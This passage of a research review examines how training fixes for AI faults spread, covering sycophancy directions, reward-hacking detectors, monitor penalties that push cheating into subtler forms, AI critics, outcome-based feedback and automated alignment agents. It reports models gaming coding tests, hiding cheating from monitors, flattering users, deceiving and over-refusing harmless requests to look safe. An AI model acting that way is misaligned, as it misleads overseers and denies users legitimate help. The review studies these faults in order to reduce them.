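A correction is more likely to spread from one fault to another if both depend on the same internal mechanism. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tested this for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated a direction, which is the average difference in the model's activations between examples with and without the behaviour. They could then add this direction to the model's activations as it answered.

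In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, true and false agreement had almost the same direction. They separated in the middle layers, and praise was distinct from both throughout. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and agreement by up to 7.9.

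One behaviour can therefore change with little effect on the others. A developer could train away gushing praise and still have a model that accepts false claims. Agreement with true claims is also separate from agreement with false ones, which is more encouraging because it suggests that a model could learn to stop endorsing mistakes without becoming contrary.

The main experiments increased false agreement and praise rather than reducing them. The researchers had kept only questions that the model could answer, so it already almost never agreed with false claims. They also changed activations directly rather than training the model. Preference training changes many parts of a model at once, and it could reduce both behaviours if raters mark down answers that contain either.

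### Corrections that spread

Some corrections do reduce faults they did not target. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied sycophancy, excessive length and the gaming of coding tests. It first showed that training a model in one fault could increase another. Training a model to game coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming the tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

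The researchers also trained detectors on one fault and tested them on another. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a bad example above a good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors scored 0.75–0.77 when trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, but only 0.55–0.62 when one of the faults was the gaming of code. Corrections also spread more between sycophancy and length than between either of them and the gaming of code. Internally, the model represented sycophancy and length similarly, but represented the gaming of code differently.

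Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the most direct counterexample in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They note that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways it cannot detect. Their method lets the model learn from the detected cheating, but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. This may be because detected and undetected cheating come from the same learned tendency, which ends up in the removed parameters. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

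Training on unrelated good behaviour can also help. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) studied a Gemma 3 model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful data. Training it on a modest amount of harmless data from another domain lowered its average misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, a large improvement that still left the model far from repaired.

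A correction need not include examples of behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary results in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* from training a model on texts that only discussed whether Claude tends to cheat. The model then cheated more after some texts and less after others. Changing how a model represents a subject can also affect both the visible and hidden forms of a fault. For example, fine-tuning Llama's early layers reduced both explicit and implicit racial bias.

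### When a correction reaches the hidden form

The effect on the hidden form depends partly on whether it still gets more reward than honest work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model works honestly 80% of the time, takes an obvious shortcut 15% of the time and takes a subtle one 5% of the time. Honest work gets a reward of 0, and either shortcut gets 1. A monitor catches 90% of obvious shortcuts and 10% of subtle ones, and each detection subtracts 3 points. The average reward is then −1.7 for an obvious shortcut and +0.7 for a subtle one.

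| At a pressure of 1 | Honest | Obvious shortcut | Subtle shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Shortcuts earn 1 extra point | 86.2% | 3.0% | 10.8% |
| Shortcuts earn nothing extra | 94.4% | 1.2% | 4.4% |

In the second row, the total share of shortcuts falls from 20% to 13.8%, but the share of subtle ones more than doubles. With the same monitor and no extra point to gain, both kinds become rarer. If the extra point remains, the monitor would have to catch more than a third of subtle shortcuts to make them less rewarding than honest work.

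Developers can sometimes fix a training task so that it no longer rewards misaligned behaviour. Anthropic says it is working to fix or remove training environments that encourage such behaviour. Developers have fewer such fixes in preference training, because the reward for a pleasing falsehood comes from the rater it pleases.

The example treats the two shortcuts as separate choices. In a real model, correcting one fault can also reduce another if both come from a shared tendency, as seems to happen with sycophancy and excessive length. This effect is likely to be weaker when the model represents the faults separately, as with agreement and praise, or when the training data contains a clear cue for when each behaviour is acceptable, as with the fish recipes.

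Where the training examples come from may matter too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. Under the same instruction, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and DPO often does not, so this result could favour reinforcement learning. But the benefit did not appear in every model, and the experiment tested how a fault spreads, so the result may not hold for corrections.

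Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. For now, developers mostly have to test for each hidden form separately, and they can miss serious ones. After security incidents involving its agents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours.

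## What happens when raters are helped to see more

If preference training leaves flaws that raters miss, then it should reduce a flaw once raters can see it. In an early hint of this, the false grasp of OpenAI's simulated robot hand disappeared once evaluators could judge depth. A full test must measure both whether raters judge better with help and whether a model trained on their judgements then has less of the flaw. Many studies include only the first measurement, which takes much less work.

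In the attention model from the theory section, a small increase in raters' attention could matter a lot. In the earlier example, a subtle flaw with a gap of 3, an attention of 0.1 and a default of 0.5 in its favour rose from 20% to 28.6% of answers at a pressure of 1. Suppose an aid raises attention to 0.3 and leaves the default unchanged. The flaw's reward becomes 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.4, and its share falls to 18.0% at the same pressure. At a pressure of 5, its share falls to 4.3% instead of rising to 47.5%. Any attention above about 0.17 makes the reward negative.

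Xing concludes that help for raters is useful only if it makes them pay more attention to the comparisons that matter, and that choosing better comparisons to label cannot replace it. An aid can also change what raters do by default, for example if they start to trust any answer that comes without critical comments.

### AI critics

One way to help raters notice more is to have a second AI list an answer's faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labelers to find faults in summaries of long passages. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the hidden flaw. Labelers who saw eight AI-written criticisms found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help. The writers judged about the same share of the labelers' criticisms valid in both groups (71% against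 73%), so the labelers were not just accepting whatever the AI suggested.

Labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The AI could also often detect a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and this gap was not clearly smaller in larger models. The study measured only the labelers, and no model was trained on the assisted ratings.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied AI-written reviews of computer code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and then rated AI-written reviews of the altered code. The researchers used these ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT, which caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

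The critic's training offers limited evidence that better-informed raters produce a better model. Contractors who had inserted a bug knew where it was, so they could tell whether a review had found a real problem or made up a plausible one. Critics trained only on ratings of reviews of unaltered code did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to. But the two sets of code also differed in how many serious bugs they contained, and an AI judge made this particular comparison.

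The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

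Critics also invent faults. Longer reviews caught more bugs but contained more false ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working alone. If a rater believes an invented fault, training pushes the model away from a good answer. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce consistent new biases, and that they did not test their assumption that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

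The benefit to raters may not last, either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts became more accurate with AI help, but not as accurate as the AI rater alone. The best results came from using the AI's verdict where it was confident and people's verdicts elsewhere. As people improved with practice, seeing only the evidence the AI had gathered no longer helped significantly, and help that steered them more towards a verdict made their ratings worse.

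The best evidence for the effect on a trained model comes from the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who found that having a second AI criticise answers reduced reward hacking. However, the judge was a small AI model, and people might use criticisms differently. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic when a judge prefers the answers revised with its help. This discourages the critic from inventing faults, since an invented fault should rarely improve an answer, but a flaw that the judge overlooks in the revised answer still doesn't reduce the critic's reward.

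### Feedback after the outcome

A rater can also wait to see what an answer leads to before judging it. The tenant who discovers the wrong notice period when she moves out can tell that the answer was wrong without reading the lease carefully. Waiting is slow and can harm people, so *RLHS* simulates the outcome. In the simulated shop described earlier, the customer decides what to buy, and the rater learns whether the product met the customer's requirement before judging the assistant's advice. Llama 3.1 70B played both the customer and the rater, and also simulated the outcomes.

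An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The method instead relies on a simulated outcome, which the assistant cannot change by exaggerating because the simulation is generated without reference to its answer. The researchers argue that this removes the incentive to exaggerate even if the simulation is inaccurate.

They then tested the trained models on 200 people, each using one of two assistants. A decision was worth −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price.

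| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally right after the conversation, but the difference became obvious once they knew the outcome. The model trained with that knowledge gave much better advice. Both measurements support the claim, although an AI supplied the ratings used in training and people only evaluated the results.

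The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. On a general benchmark, the average score for avoiding hallucination rose from 0.44 in the original model to 0.50 with outcome-based training, while a measure of sycophancy fell only from 0.685 to 0.667. Training on immediate ratings made both slightly worse.

A shop is a favourable setting for later feedback, because a product either has the feature or lacks it. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not have noticed if the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Later feedback can also reward harm, as when some of Williams and colleagues' simulated users gave higher ratings after doing something harmful and enjoying it.

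### Rewards for correct answers

For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead of relying on the rater's impression. Rewarding correctness made models more accurate in the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues.

These checks test only the final result, so a flattering answer and a plain one earn the same reward if both reach the correct result. Flattery therefore becomes rarer only if it tends to accompany mistakes. Olmo 3's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came during the stage that rewarded checkable answers. That stage also included AI judges, so the checks may not have caused the rise, but they did not prevent it.

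A check can also be incomplete. Wen and colleagues' programming reward, for example, used only the two easiest tests. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in a checkable reward as a mistake in its specification, since a correct check would distinguish good answers from bad ones. Developers can fix such a mistake once they find it, but few people know how to specify what counts as good advice about a friendship.

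### A penalty for agreement

Developers can instead leave the raters' choices alone and subtract a charge for agreeing with a user who is wrong:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. In the notation of the theory section, agreement increases when m₁, the average of exp(k·r) among agreeing answers, exceeds m₀, the same average among corrections. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−k·λ). The smallest sufficient penalty makes the two averages equal:

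λ = max(0, (1/k) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the earlier example, where agreement always scored 1 and corrections scored 0 or occasionally 5, the formula gives a penalty of 0.37 at a pressure of 0.1. At a pressure of 1, no penalty is needed, because the rare corrections that score 5 already outweigh agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training, so it keeps as much as possible of what raters liked. But it only prevents an increase in agreement, so a model that was already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning would stay that way. The formula also sets a separate penalty for each prompt, which is impractical. A simpler version uses one penalty for all prompts, but it holds agreement steady only on average.

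*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an earlier test with a penalty of a different size. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on about 400 labelled examples to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations. A user then told a chat model that they liked or disliked each of 300 poems. The model wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the researchers picked the one with the highest reward.

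With the reward model UltraRM, picking from more comments made the chosen ones depend more on the user's opinion. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward reversed this. With another reward model, Starling-RM, picking from more comments already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. Yet a chat model trained on Starling-RM's scores was slightly more sycophantic than the model it came from, which suggests that the effect of selecting answers with a reward model only imperfectly predicts the effect of training on it. Papadatos and Freedman did not train a model with the penalty or measure whether the comments became worse in other ways. Some of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems, so the test resembled its training data.

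If a detector misses some forms of sycophancy, training can still increase them. Suppose a model corrects the user 60% of the time, agrees openly 20% of the time and implies agreement 20% of the time, for instance by leaving out contrary evidence. Raters give both kinds of agreement a reward of 0.5, and the detector subtracts 1 from the reward for open agreement but misses the implied kind. At a pressure of 5, implied agreement rises to 80% of answers while open agreement falls to 0.5%, so anyone relying on the detector would think sycophancy had almost disappeared.

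Without the penalty, both kinds would have reached 44.5%, so the penalty still helps a little overall. Shapira and colleagues recognise the danger, noting that a stance is often implicit and that neutrality is hard to tell from mild endorsement. Applying the penalty also requires knowing when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

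### Written principles and AI judges

An AI judge can apply written principles to every answer without tiring, as in *Constitutional AI*. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such feedback could avoid the biases of human raters. The two reward models in the poem experiment fit this idea, since Starling-RM learned only from AI judgements and UltraRM from both AI and human ones. But Starling-RM is also smaller, and Papadatos and Freedman point out that its training judgements came from a model prone to sycophancy.

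AI judges have biases of their own. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the judges chose flattering answers much more often than people did. When Wu pressed AI judges to reconsider a verdict, most of them abandoned it. A principle against flattery helps only if the judge can recognise flattery.

An AI judge can also be right for the wrong reason. It might choose the curt, correct lease summary because it is shorter, and a training method that checks only its verdict would reinforce that preference for shorter summaries. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a judge to write a criticism before it chooses, and uses a small number of costly human criticisms to teach it what to look for. The rest of the training data has only verdicts.

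Checking the AI criticisms is another problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tests automatic ways of checking them on 49 comparisons in which the criticisms were marked by hand as correct or incorrect. One way is to ask another AI model. Others measure how far the criticism overlaps with what human critics wrote, either on every point or only on the main ones. Overlap is a poor measure for hidden flaws, because an AI judge gets no credit for finding a real fault that every human critic missed.

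### Ten failures with benchmarks

A much broader attempt uses no human raters. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce known faults in small open models. The ten faults included sycophancy, deception, social bias and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

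The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 50%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. All ten faults became less common. For every fault, the best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They generally did better than the untrained model in Petri too, an audit in which another AI model invents scenarios to provoke the fault.

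The benchmarks for covert social bias compared how models describe men and women, or people of different races, in texts such as reference letters. A rater who reads one letter would rarely notice this bias. Training reduced the bias once the agents had a measure of it, and the improvement extended to stories about people in other occupations.

The unseen benchmarks test subtler forms only to a limited extent, because the researchers chose them to involve the same mechanism in a new setting. They note, for example, that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and that fixing one may not fix the other. Two further experiments show how narrow an improvement can be. Agents that saw only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. In a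 similar experiment with jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards), the average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues also restricted the kinds of training the agents could use. One benchmark measured whether the model's feedback on a text changed with the user's opinion of it. Another used the forum posts from ELEPHANT to test whether the model avoided reassuring people who had behaved badly.

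| Training allowed | Improvement in feedback | Improvement on forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus learning from a frozen copy of the model | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Simple methods made biased feedback much less common but hardly changed social sycophancy, even though the agents were trying to reduce both. A developer who tracked only feedback would have thought the problem half solved. Better methods reduced social sycophancy too, so it could be corrected, though less easily than biased feedback. These results come from single runs on one model with 2 billion parameters.

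Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour elsewhere. In the Petri audit, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 on deception, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the top method to 5.7, so moving from the middle of the ranking to the top brought no visible gain. In another search, the agents could run training only for ideas that an AI judge considered surprising. The best of these methods beat the winner of the ordinary search on the sycophancy benchmarks, but in the audit it was only slightly better than the untrained model.

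The agents also rediscovered that the easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model against ten faults at once, the method with the highest safety score more than doubled the score of the best acceptable one, but it refused too many harmless requests. Of 73 rejected methods, 69 failed for this reason. There was little sign that reducing one fault made another worse, and about a third of the methods reduced all ten.

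In the main experiment, the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the checks because the test had too few questions for losses of that size to be statistically significant.

### Costs and what remains unseen

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost at most about $960 per fault, not counting the computers used for training. The researchers paid human experts $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. Building a measurement worth optimizing is now more likely to be the expensive part.

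| Remedy | Main cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI critics | Training the critic, and raters' time to check its claims | Flaws the critic cannot explain, and good answers it wrongly faults |
| Feedback after the outcome | Waiting, or building a simulation | Harms that come later or that the simulation leaves out |
| Checks of correctness | Answer keys and thorough tests | Tone, omissions and anything else outside the check |
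| Agreement penalty | Labelled examples, and knowing when users are wrong | Agreement the detector does not recognise |
| AI judges with principles | Writing the principles and checking the judge | Faults the judge shares or cannot recognise |
| Training against benchmarks | Several different benchmarks for each fault | Faults nobody has measured |

Chen and colleagues accept that their agents cannot address a fault that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could happen if AI agents took on that work anyway. Many of the tasks have no clear standard of success, so the agents' research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust a remedy that had failed, much as a rater approves a fluent summary of a lease she has not read.
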